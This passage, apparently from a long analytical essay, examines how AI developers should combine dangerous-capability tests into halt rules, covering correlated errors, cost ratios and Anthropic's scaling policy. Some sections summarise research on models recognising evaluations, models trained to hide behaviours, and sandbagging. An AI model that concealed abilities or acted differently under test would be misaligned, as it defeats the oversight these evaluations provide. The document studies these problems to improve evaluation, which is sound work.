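| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

From the third test on, extra tests add almost nothing. The correlation between any two of these tests is 0.44, lower than in the stool-test data, but five tests still miss about 300 times as many dangers as the independence formula predicts. A model that passes all five has a 1.8 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 0.006 percent. The missed models pass every test, so evaluators see no mixed results that could alert them.

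Even a rare shared cause of failure can greatly raise the miss rate. If one dangerous model in 100 defeated all five tests, the suite would miss about 1 percent of dangerous models, more than 30 times the 0.03 percent expected if the tests failed independently.

The common cause also nearly removes the any-failure rule's advantage in sensitivity, which was large when misses were independent. The any-failure rule now misses 10.0 percent of dangerous models, and the 3-of-5 rule misses 11.0 percent. If false alarms are still independent, the any-failure rule halts 41 percent of harmless models, compared with 0.9 percent under the 3-of-5 rule.

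Shared false alarms make the all-failures rule halt more harmless models. If the answers to every test had leaked into the training data of one harmless model in 20, the rule would halt one harmless model in 20 instead of one in 100,000.

One different test can do more than many similar ones. A sixth test that catches only half of the dangerous models the other five miss would cut the share missed from 10 percent to 5 percent. The same holds for safety measures in general. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several layers of protection together fail once in ten billion cases, and notes that this rate holds only if the layers fail independently.

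### Likely common causes in AI suites

Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out what a model can do, probably affects the most tests at once. One form of it comes from the cap evaluators usually put on the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model may process on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raised the caps to between ten and a thousand times the usual level on seven benchmarks and let models submit repeated answers. Higher caps substantially improved scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line computer work. Newer models scored higher when the caps were high, so a fixed cap may hide more ability with each generation.

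A developer that applies one tight budget cap to a whole suite therefore lowers many scores together, though not equally, since some benchmarks gained less than others from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues did not measure how often danger tests miss the same model. But this common cause is unusually easy to check for, because the developer can raise the budget and see whether the scores keep rising.

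Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the same institute for two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, version 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent of cases, so the models' output alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

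It is less clear whether recognition changes the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In some experiments, models behaved more safely when they reasoned about being tested, but in another there was little effect in models with public weights. If recognition does change the results, it could distort every behavioural test in a suite in the same direction.

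Shared graders are the best-measured cause of tests failing together. Developers often have an AI model grade open-ended answers, and some use a panel of several models to reduce errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the meaning of one related to the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

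Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine graders this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. More graders with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The items were partly chosen because people disagreed about them, so graders may share fewer errors on clear-cut answers. However, Kohli also found about two effective votes when the task was to choose the better of two AI responses.

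The formula is less useful for the any-failure rule. It gives 1.8 effective tests for the suite of five with the common cause, and 1.8 independent tests would miss about 5.5 percent of dangers. The suite actually misses 10 percent. The estimate is too low because an effective number measures how well errors average out and does not account for a group of models that every test misses.

Choosing graders from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A single grader's bias affects every test it grades. In *FUSE* (2026), a suite for chemical, biological and cyber dangers, the main grader was a GPT model,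 and the paper reports an offset of 7.9 points in the harm scores of GPT models. *FUSE* also encountered undisclosed filters that some providers place in front of their models. Such a filter can make a model look safe on the whole suite without changing its abilities.

Tests might also fail together because their tasks come from the same sources. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions correlated at 0.6 or more, and on three of four question sets, averaging the models' answers hardly reduced the shared error. The paper suggests that similar training text or the way the questions were built could cause the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main reason.

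That study and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at many models answering the same question, whereas a danger suite runs many tests on one model. They show that flawed questions and similar training can produce shared errors, but they don't provide a correlation to use in the formulas for a danger suite. To estimate one, someone would have to run the suite on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

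### What a reference standard would provide

Elschner, Laroucau and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, compared blood tests for glanders, a contagious horse disease that can also infect people. They had samples from 254 infected animals and 2,959 uninfected ones, so they could count each combination of results and didn't have to assume that the tests were independent. The standard test gave 108 false positives and a second test, the Western blot, gave 18. Only two samples were false positives on both, compared with 0.7 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both tests to be positive would remove nearly all the false alarms and still detect 242 of the 254 infected animals.

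They had trouble finding enough infected animals because authorities usually destroy a horse that tests positive before anyone can take more samples. For 112 of the 254 animals, they relied on symptoms and contact with an outbreak instead of a laboratory finding.

AI developers have a much harder time measuring error rates, because nobody has a set of a few hundred models known to be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and nobody should create one. Following up only the models that fail a screen also biases the estimates, a problem called verification bias. A developer can instead try to infer the error rates from how often the tests agree, or deliberately build models with a known but less harmful trait.

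### Inferring error rates from agreement

A latent class model treats the truth about each case as a hidden, or latent, variable. It looks for the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that would best reproduce the observed pattern of results. Suppose that a developer runs three of the fictional tests on 1,000 models and knows only how many tests each model fails. If the tests are independent, the expected counts are:

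| Tests failed | Models |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 1 | 228 |
| 0 | 657 |

If 17 percent of results are positive and harmless models fail at random, few models should fail all three tests. But 52 do, which suggests a separate group that fails most of them. If the three tests are equally accurate, we can calculate a base rate of 10 percent, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 from the counts. We must also assume that dangerous models fail more often than harmless ones, because otherwise we could swap the two groups' labels and still fit the counts.

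The method needs three tests because two leave more unknowns than the data can determine. Two tests have five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the base rate. They produce four patterns of results, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supply only three independent numbers. Three tests have seven unknowns, and their eight patterns supply seven independent numbers. Mathevon and colleagues credit the method to Hui and Walter, who showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if there are two populations with different base rates, since there are then six unknowns and six independent numbers.

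This balance leaves nothing over for estimating dependence. Each pair of tests would add two covariances, so researchers have to assume that some are zero, restrict them or bring in outside knowledge. A wrong assumption can go unnoticed. Take the suite with the common cause again, where one dangerous model in ten passes everything, and fit a latent class model that assumes independence to the results of three tests:

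| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 9.1% |
| Sensitivity of each test | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Specificity of each test | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dangers missed by the any-failure rule | 10.1% | 0.14% |

The method has counted nearly all the dangerous models that pass the suite as harmless, because their results match those of harmless models that pass. The developer most needs to find this error, but checking the fit would not reveal it, because the estimates reproduce the observed results exactly.

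Mathevon and colleagues applied the method to 1,197 sheep, using two similar blood tests and a test for bacterial DNA in dung. The two blood tests agreed on 95 percent of the sheep, but the best-fitting model, which allowed for dependence, estimated their sensitivities at only 17 and 18 percent. They agreed so often largely because most results were negative, including most of those from infected sheep. Models that ignored the dependence between the blood tests and the dung test fitted worse and made the tests look more accurate. Even with 1,197 animals, the plausible range for the dung test's sensitivity was 29 to 70 percent, so a developer with a few dozen models would learn very little this way.

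Latent class models are more practical for checking graders, since a developer may have thousands of graded answers, but dependence is still a problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models rate the same items repeatedly and found that ten ratings contained as much information as one or two independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the error rates and overstated the certainty of those estimates. The paper adds a parameter for the correlation and recommends checking a small sample against human labels before trusting the results. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest testing whether graders' errors are still correlated after accounting for uncertainty about the right answer.

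Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if AI raters' errors can depend on each other in any way, then without some outside check their answers are compatible with every base rate from 0 to 100 percent, even when the raters all agree. This is because any base rate fits the data if true and false cases produce the same mix of answers. Assuming that true cases tend to get at least as many positive answers as false ones does not help, because the two mixes can still be equal.

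Chen and colleagues instead derive limits from minimum values for sensitivity and specificity that someone has established independently. If 17 percent of models fail a test, and outside evidence shows that its sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.90, then:

highest possible base rate = 0.17 / 0.80 = 21%

lowest possible base rate = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.90 = 7.8%

Measures of consistency have a similar weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a grader that was wrong 4.72 percent of the time. A common reliability score ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which answers the grader had to mark. The score therefore does not prove whether a grader is accurate.

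### Testing the tests on planted traits

The other approach is to train a model to have a known trait, hide the trait from the testers and count how often they find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and is trained not to admit to it.

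An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a wide variety of prompts written by another AI model.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. The training looks like a common cause of failure, since it weakened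 nearly every method of finding the behaviour.

Other misses overlapped less. Giving the agent summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations automatically, raised detection of excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered detection of a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. If the runs were independent, doing one run with the summaries and one without, and accepting a success from either, would find these two behaviours about 85 percent of the time on average, compared with about 60 percent for either run alone.

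A developer cannot use these percentages as sensitivities for its own danger suite. The planted behaviours are mostly habits, whereas many danger evaluations test abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that develops during normal training. They also think that better use of the tools could raise the detection rates. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows which. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark also cannot be used to estimate specificity.

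In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied hidden ability more directly. They trained some models to perform below their real level on certain tests and included harmless models as decoys. The testers missed some of the underperforming models and wrongly accused some of the decoys. The researchers say they cannot estimate error rates from only ten models and one team of testers.

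The comparisons probably carry over to real dangers better than the percentages do. If two tests repeatedly miss the same planted models, a developer has reason to doubt that they would fail independently on a real danger. If they miss different planted models, that is weaker evidence that they would fail independently, because a dangerous model might have a feature that defeats both tests and that the planted models lack.

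Planted models also can't confirm the low error rates that the independence formulas produce. If a suite caught all of 56 planted models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That calculation treats the 56 as independent cases, although the models in *AuditBench* share 14 behaviours. Showing that five tests miss no more than 0.03 percent of dangers would take more than 9,000 planted models with no misses.

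## Choosing a rule from the base rate and the costs of error

How many failures should lead to a halt depends on the tests' error rates, on how common dangerous models are, and on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one.

### The expected-cost criterion

Suppose that a developer has seen all the test results and puts the probability of danger at p. Let M be the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false halt. Deploying has an expected cost of p × M, because it is an error only if the model is dangerous. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Halting is cheaper if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × F gives the criterion:

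halt if [p / (1 − p)] × [M / F] > 1

The first bracket is the odds of danger after the tests, which combine the base rate with the likelihood ratio of the results. The second is the cost ratio. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false halt, the developer should halt once the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent.

Böttcher and Felder trace this idea to 1884, when Charles Sanders Peirce calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts by weighing the gains from correct warnings against the losses from false ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same criterion for AI models. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and, before seeing any results, thinks the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. The regulator should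 then allow deployment only if the results are at least 100 times more probable for an acceptable model than for an unacceptable one. Suppose the model gave no harmful answers on a benchmark, and an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as an unacceptable one. If an unacceptable model gives them 1 percent of the time, the benchmark needs at least 915 prompts, and if it gives them 0.01 percent of the time, about 92,000.

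M and F have to include the benefit a correct decision would have brought. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a formula that adds the benefit of being right to the cost of being wrong, separately for cases with and without the condition. For a developer, M is the difference in value between halting a dangerous model and deploying it, and F is the difference in value between deploying a harmless model and halting it.

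M is also smaller than the worst harm the model could do, because a dangerous ability causes harm only if someone misuses it. Suppose misuse has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost $200 billion, and a false halt costs $200 million. M is then $20 billion, and the cost ratio is 100. If misuse were certain, the ratio would be 1,000. These figures are invented, but a developer could substitute and publish its own estimates.

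### Two tests that disagree

With two of the fictional tests and a base rate of 10 percent, the criterion gives a break-even cost ratio for each number of failures. It is the number of harmless models with that result divided by the number of dangerous ones:

| Tests failed | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Halt if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 32 | 162 | 5.1 |
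| 0 | 4 | 729 | 182 |

The choice between the any-failure and all-failures rules depends on the middle row, where the tests disagree. The any-failure rule is better if a missed danger is more than about five times as bad as a false halt. Otherwise, the all-failures rule is better.

At extreme cost ratios neither rule is best, because the tests cannot change the decision. Above 182, the developer should halt even a model that passes both tests, and below 0.14 it should deploy even a model that fails both. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the same limits for doctors, who should withhold treatment without testing below one probability of disease and treat without testing above a higher one.

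In *Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests*, Hershey, Cebul and Williams (1986) extended this approach to two tests. They compared ten strategies that differ in the tests used, whether doctors run them together or in sequence, and what doctors do when the results disagree. They then calculated the best strategy for each probability of disease.

Böttcher and Felder map the best strategy for each combination of disease probability and benefit-to-harm ratio, taking into account the cost and discomfort of testing. One of their examples uses two blood tests for prostate cancer in a group of men of whom 26 percent had the disease. The ratio here is the benefit of treating a man with cancer divided by the harm of treating a healthy man. Requiring both tests to be positive is best when this ratio is between 0.9 and 2.9, and using a single test is best from 2.9 to 7.3. Treating if either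 test is positive, which corresponds to halting on any failure, is best only from 7.3 to 8.1. Above 8.1, it is best to treat without testing. The range for the any-failure rule is narrow because these tests are weak. The more sensitive one has a specificity of only 40 percent, so doctors learn little from a lone positive, and even two negatives are not very reassuring.

### Five tests

For five fictional tests, the same calculation gives a band of cost ratios in which each rule is best. The table also shows how the bands move with a lower base rate and with correlated errors:

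| Halt if the model fails | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10%, correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 0.0003 to 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.6 |
| At least four | 0.01 to 0.36 | 0.11 to 3.9 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| At least three | 0.36 to 13 | 3.9 to 141 | 2.3 to 8.1 |
| At least two | 13 to 460 | 141 to 5,070 | 8.1 to 34 |
| At least one | 460 to 16,600 | 5,070 to 183,000 | 34 to 390 |
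| No test at all | Above 16,600 | Above 183,000 | Above 390 |

With independent tests, replacing a pass with a failure multiplies the odds of danger by 36, so each boundary is 36 times the one before. A rough cost ratio is therefore often good enough. For example, at a base rate of 10 percent, two people who put the ratio at 20 and at 400 should both halt at two failures.

A developer with a cost ratio above 16,600 should halt a model that passes everything, because five passes still leave the odds of danger at about 1 to 16,600. That developer needs more or better evidence before it can release anything. If the cost ratio were a million, eight passes on independent fictional tests would be enough.

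### What the base rate changes

Lowering the base rate from 10 to 1 percent multiplies every boundary by 11. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the developer should halt at one failure if 10 percent of models are dangerous, but wait for two if 1 percent are. A lower base rate therefore favours rules with higher specificity over rules with higher sensitivity. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* makes the same point with invented cancer tests, treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm. When 20 percent of patients have cancer, a test with 99 percent sensitivity is best, but at 12.5 percent a more specific test with 90 percent sensitivity does better.

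Grave harm alone therefore does not justify halting on a single failure. Swets and colleagues discuss inspections for cracks in aircraft wings, where a miss can kill many passengers and a false alarm costs money and causes inconvenience. Cracks are so rare that even a moderate cut-off can produce more false alarms than an airline can handle, though the possible deaths seem to call for a very low one.

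People often leave a rule unchanged when the base rate changes. Swets and colleagues describe early HIV tests whose manufacturers had set the cut-offs for screening donated blood. Doctors later used the same cut-offs to diagnose people in groups where between 30 and 45,000 per 100,000 were infected. If the costs of error were the same in every group, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive diagnosis should have ranged from about 3,000 in the group with the fewest infections to about 1 in the group with the most.

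AI developers could make the opposite mistake by keeping a rule that was reasonable for weak models but is much too lenient for more capable ones. As models become more capable, a larger share of new ones probably crosses any given threshold. If the base rate rose from 1 to 50 percent, the cost ratio above which one failure justifies a halt would fall from 5,070 to 51. *Removable Defects* (2026), which studies when an automated system should pass a decision to someone else, argues that designers should vary the threshold for doing so with the stakes instead of fixing it as an engineering constant.

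### What correlated errors change

The table's last column assumes that some dangerous models are harder to catch than others, whichever test the developer uses, and that some harmless models are more prone to false alarms. Each model has its own probability of failing a test, which varies around an average of 0.80 for dangerous models and 0.10 for harmless ones. The number of failures then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which Kaur recommends for related prompts in a benchmark.

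Correlated results are weaker evidence, so the bands narrow. At a cost ratio of 100, the developer should halt at two failures if the tests are independent but at one if they have this correlation. At a cost ratio of 1,000, five passes are no longer enough for release.

For two tests, the effect of correlation depends on which errors are correlated. If misses and false alarms both have a correlation of 0.5, the break-even ratio between the two basic rules stays at 5.1, because the tests disagree less often, by the same proportion, on dangerous and harmless models. If only the misses are correlated, the ratio rises to 10, which weakens the case for the any-failure rule. If only the false alarms are correlated, it falls to 2.5, which strengthens the case.

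If a common-cause error hides one dangerous model in ten from the entire suite, a model that fails exactly one of the five tests is less likely to be dangerous than a model that passes them all (0.02 percent versus 1.8 percent). The single failure shows that the error is not hiding this model's ability, so its four passes are credible. Requiring three failures is the best counting rule for cost ratios from about 0.9 to 67, and requiring two is best from 67 to 82. Above 82, halting every model is better, so the any-failure rule is never the best choice. A developer who suspects such an error should look for it before deciding how many failures to require.

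### Reading a policy backwards

The criterion also works in reverse. If we know when a policy leads to a halt, we can calculate which relative weights on missed dangers and unnecessary halts would justify it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) does this with patients' choices. If a man would have a prostate biopsy at a 20 percent risk of cancer but not at a lower one, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20 percent are 1 to 4. A man who waited for a 50 percent risk would treat the two errors as equally bad, which Vickers and colleagues think few men would do.

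Official guidelines can contain judgements about the costs of error without stating them. Böttcher and Felder examine European advice from 2013 on testing for heart disease, which recommended no tests for patients whose probability of disease was below 15 percent. The reasoning was that the tests are wrong about 15 percent of the time, so testing these patients would produce more wrong diagnoses than not testing them. This reasoning treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

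A fixed error limit can be too strict in one case and too lenient in another. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) compared the usual limit for approving drugs in the United States, a 2.5 percent chance of approving an ineffective one, with the limit that would minimise expected harm. They found that the best limit was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no existing therapy, and below 2.5 percent for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer.

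Applied to the five fictional tests at a base rate of 10 percent, the method gives these implied judgements:

| Policy | What it implies about a missed danger |
|---|---|
| Halt at one failure | At least 460 times as bad as a false halt |
| Halt at two | Between 13 and 460 times as bad |
| Halt at three | At most 13 times as bad |
| Halt only at five | At most a hundredth as bad |

The last row is hard to defend for any serious danger, since it means the developer would rather release 100 dangerous models than hold back one harmless model. Halting at three failures is also doubtful if the danger is mass death and a false halt causes a few months' delay.

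Policy writers could reply that they assume a lower base rate. Halting only at three failures is consistent with a cost ratio of 1,000 if fewer than about 0.14 percent of models are dangerous. This defence is legitimate, but it commits them to a figure that others can dispute. If they instead say that their tests are correlated, they should state how strongly.

People will also choose different ratios if the errors affect them differently. *Interpreting diagnostic accuracy studies for patient care* notes that those who pay for health care may weigh false positives differently from patients and doctors. A developer bears most of the loss from a false halt, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false halt, but the developer would bear only a hundredth of the harm, the developer's own ratio is 10. At a base rate of 10 percent,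 it would halt at three failures when it should halt at one.

Any such ratio is a value judgement, and developers may be reluctant to publish one. If none is stated, evaluators still apply one implicitly, and each may apply a different one. In a US Air Force study that Swets and colleagues describe, 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100 percent. *Composite endpoints for malaria case-management* weights the two possible errors in treating malaria and concedes that the weighting is subjective, but argues that it is "at least explicit" and easy to vary.

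### The case for halting on any failure

The main argument for the any-failure rule is that a missed danger may be irreversible, while a developer can lift a halt. Once someone has copied a model's weights or used its help to make a weapon, later tests cannot undo the harm. Halting a harmless model causes a delay, but further testing can clear it. A one-month pause costs roughly a twelfth as much as a year-long one, so its cost ratio is about 12 times as high. If a developer's ratio is 50 for a year-long pause, it is about 600 for a one-month pause, which is high enough to justify pausing after one failure when the base rate is 10 percent.

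Uncertainty about the costs also favours strictness. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 models, counting each false halt as 1:

| Rule | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 100 | Cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at one failure | 369 | 372 | 401 |
| Halt at two | 77 | 141 | 745 |
| Halt at three | 37 | 587 | 5,800 |
| Halt every model | 900 | 900 | 900 |

A developer who halts at one failure when the true ratio is 5 loses about 330 units more than under the best rule. One who halts at three failures when the true ratio is 1,000 loses about 5,400 more. The loss from being too strict can't exceed the loss from halting every harmless model, but the loss from being too lenient has no such limit.

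A developer who is unsure of the ratio should use its average, because expected cost rises in proportion to the ratio. If the ratio is 50 with a probability of 90 percent and 5,000 with a probability of 10 percent, the average is 545. The developer should then halt at one failure, even though the ratio is probably 50. This argument is sound, but a tiny chance of an enormous loss could raise the average so far that no test result would permit a release.

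### The case against it

Under the any-failure rule, false halts become more common as the developer adds tests, and at a low base rate they far outnumber justified halts. With five fictional tests and a base rate of 1 percent, only one in 42 models that the rule halts is dangerous.

People stop trusting alarms that are usually false. Swets and colleagues describe cockpit warnings that gave so many false alarms that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of a similar failure in AI evaluation, in which other priorities override accurate results.

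The any-failure rule loses its advantage if staff wrongly dismiss even a small share of true alarms. With five independent fictional tests, halting at one failure misses 0.03 percent of dangerous models and halting at two misses 0.7 percent. The any-failure rule would miss more dangerous models than the 2-of-5 rule if staff wrongly dismissed more than about one in 150 of its true alarms and none of the 2-of-5 rule's. It would probably still produce more false halts.

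Halting on any failure also gives a team under pressure to release a reason to drop tests or raise the score that counts as a failure, since each additional test can only make a halt more likely. If the team drops three of the five tests, the remaining two catch 96 percent of dangerous models and clear 81 percent of harmless ones. The full suite with a 2-of-5 rule would have caught 99.3 percent and cleared 91.9 percent, so the policy that seems stricter ends up worse on both measures. The all-failures rule instead gives the team a reason to add a test that no model will fail.

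These objections concern how organisations behave, and a developer can partly answer them by committing to a test suite in advance or having outsiders run it. But better discipline won't reduce the number of false halts while the tests and their cut-offs stay the same, because that number follows arithmetically from them.

### Setting the cut-offs together

Defenders of the any-failure rule can reply that a developer can change the cut-offs as a suite grows. The developer can choose an acceptable rate of false halts for the whole suite, then set each test's cut-off to meet it. To keep the rate at 5 percent with ten independent tests, each test needs a specificity of about 0.995, because 0.995^10 is 0.951. Correlation between the tests cannot push the rate above 5 percent, because *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the upper limit as the sum of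 the individual tests' false-positive rates, here ten times 0.5 percent.

The price is sensitivity. How high it is depends on how much the scores of dangerous and harmless models overlap. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original cut-off gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Raising the cut-offs to hold false halts at about 5 percent gives:

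| Number of tests | Specificity of each | Sensitivity of each | Suite sensitivity if independent | Suite sensitivity at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 68% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 93% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 98% | 33% |

If misses are independent, halting on any failure across ten strict tests catches 98 percent of dangerous models, and 69 percent of the models halted are dangerous, compared with 15 percent at the original cut-offs. The strict cut-offs miss about 2 percent more of the dangerous models but avoid about 540 false halts per 1,000 models. That trade is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is less than about 280 times as bad as a false halt.

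If the tests all miss the same models, however, the suite catches only 33 percent of dangerous models, less than half the share that a single test with a moderate cut-off would catch. A developer who raises the cut-offs relies on each test to catch models the others miss, and shared weaknesses may prevent that.

Requiring several failures can also control false halts, without raising the cut-offs. With ten independent tests at their original cut-offs, requiring five failures catches 99.4 percent of dangerous models and halts only 0.2 percent of harmless ones, better than the strict any-failure rule on both measures. Several moderately bad scores can be strong evidence together, but a rule that halts only on an extreme score ignores them. The strict any-failure rule makes more sense if a dangerous model is likely to produce one extreme result, such as completing a long attack without help.

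A specificity of 0.995 is also hard to verify. To show it with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need to test about 600 harmless models without a false alarm. Old, weak models are easy to find, but they provide little evidence about whether a capable and harmless model would trigger the test.

### Responses milder than a halt

This section has so far assumed that a failure leads either to a full halt or to nothing, but developers can also add safeguards, limit access or test further. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides for a pause in development only "in the worst case". Swets and colleagues note that when several actions are available, a decision-maker can set a separate threshold for each.

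A milder response than a halt needs less evidence because a false alarm costs less. For safeguards, the relevant ratio is the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous, divided by their cost if it is harmless. Suppose the cost ratio for a full halt is 50, so a developer with no other option should halt at two failures. Suppose also that safeguards cost a twentieth as much as a halt and prevent 80 percent of the harm. If a false halt costs 1, the safeguards prevent a loss of 40 and cost 0.05, so their ratio is 800. At a base rate of 10 percent, one failure is enough to justify them.

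Compared with adding safeguards, a halt would prevent the remaining loss of 10 at an extra cost of 0.95, a ratio of about 10.5, which calls for three failures. The best policy is therefore to add safeguards after one or two failures and halt after three or more. The any-failure rule is right for adding safeguards, but having safeguards available makes the developer slower to halt.

Further testing is worthwhile if it costs less than the errors it prevents. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) measured this on two datasets, one on the electronic properties of materials and one on the toxicity of chemicals. Immediate decisions based on the available benchmark results were wrong for 20.3 percent of the materials. A more cautious rule decided only 2.5 percent of cases immediately and sent the rest for another measurement, which reduced the error rate to 0.13 percent. This rule had the lower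 total cost as long as a measurement cost less than about 21 percent as much as a wrong decision. For the chemicals, where immediate decisions were wrong only 1.2 percent of the time, that limit was about 1.2 percent.

A model that fails two of the five fictional tests has a 7 percent probability of being dangerous. With a cost ratio of 50, the developer should halt, at an expected cost of 0.93 false halts. A study that always gave the right answer would therefore be worth running if its total cost, including the delay, were below 0.93 false halts. For a model with one failure, the limit would be 0.11. Real studies are sometimes wrong, so their limits are lower.

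This depends on how well the milder response works. If the safeguards in the example prevented only 5 percent of the harm, their ratio would fall from 800 to 50, and the ratio for halting in addition to using them would also be 50. The developer should then halt at two failures, as it would without safeguards.

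## Which rules AI developers' published frameworks follow

AI developers don't call their policies "believe the positive" or "believe the negative", so readers have to work out the rule from the text. The rule depends mostly on which results trigger a halt or stronger safeguards, which results clear a model, and who may set a result aside. Anthropic has changed its policy on these points several times since 2023, moving from a fixed count to judgement.

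### Anthropic's first policy counted tasks

Anthropic (2023) included a k-of-n rule in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. To test for the second danger, Anthropic listed five sample tasks and set the trigger at passing at least half, or three of the five. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

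The policy therefore used the any-failure rule for the ten tries at each task, a 3-of-5 rule for the tasks, and the any-failure rule again for the two dangers. The ten tries make a large difference. If a model has the same chance of success on every try, and all tries are independent, the chances of reaching the trigger are:

| Success rate per try | Chance of passing a task in ten tries | Chance of reaching the trigger | Same, with one try per task |
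|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |

Anthropic allowed ten tries because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily. It also intended the tests to trigger somewhat below the level of real concern, so that training would not push a model past that level between rounds of testing.

If a test triggered and the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could resume training only after writing new tests and publishing a changed policy approved by its board.

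The count lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the self-replication trigger into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. It also stopped naming its tests in advance. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), preset tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also admitted that it had already replaced the five sample tasks without updating the policy, although the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring an update.

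### What it takes to rule a threshold out

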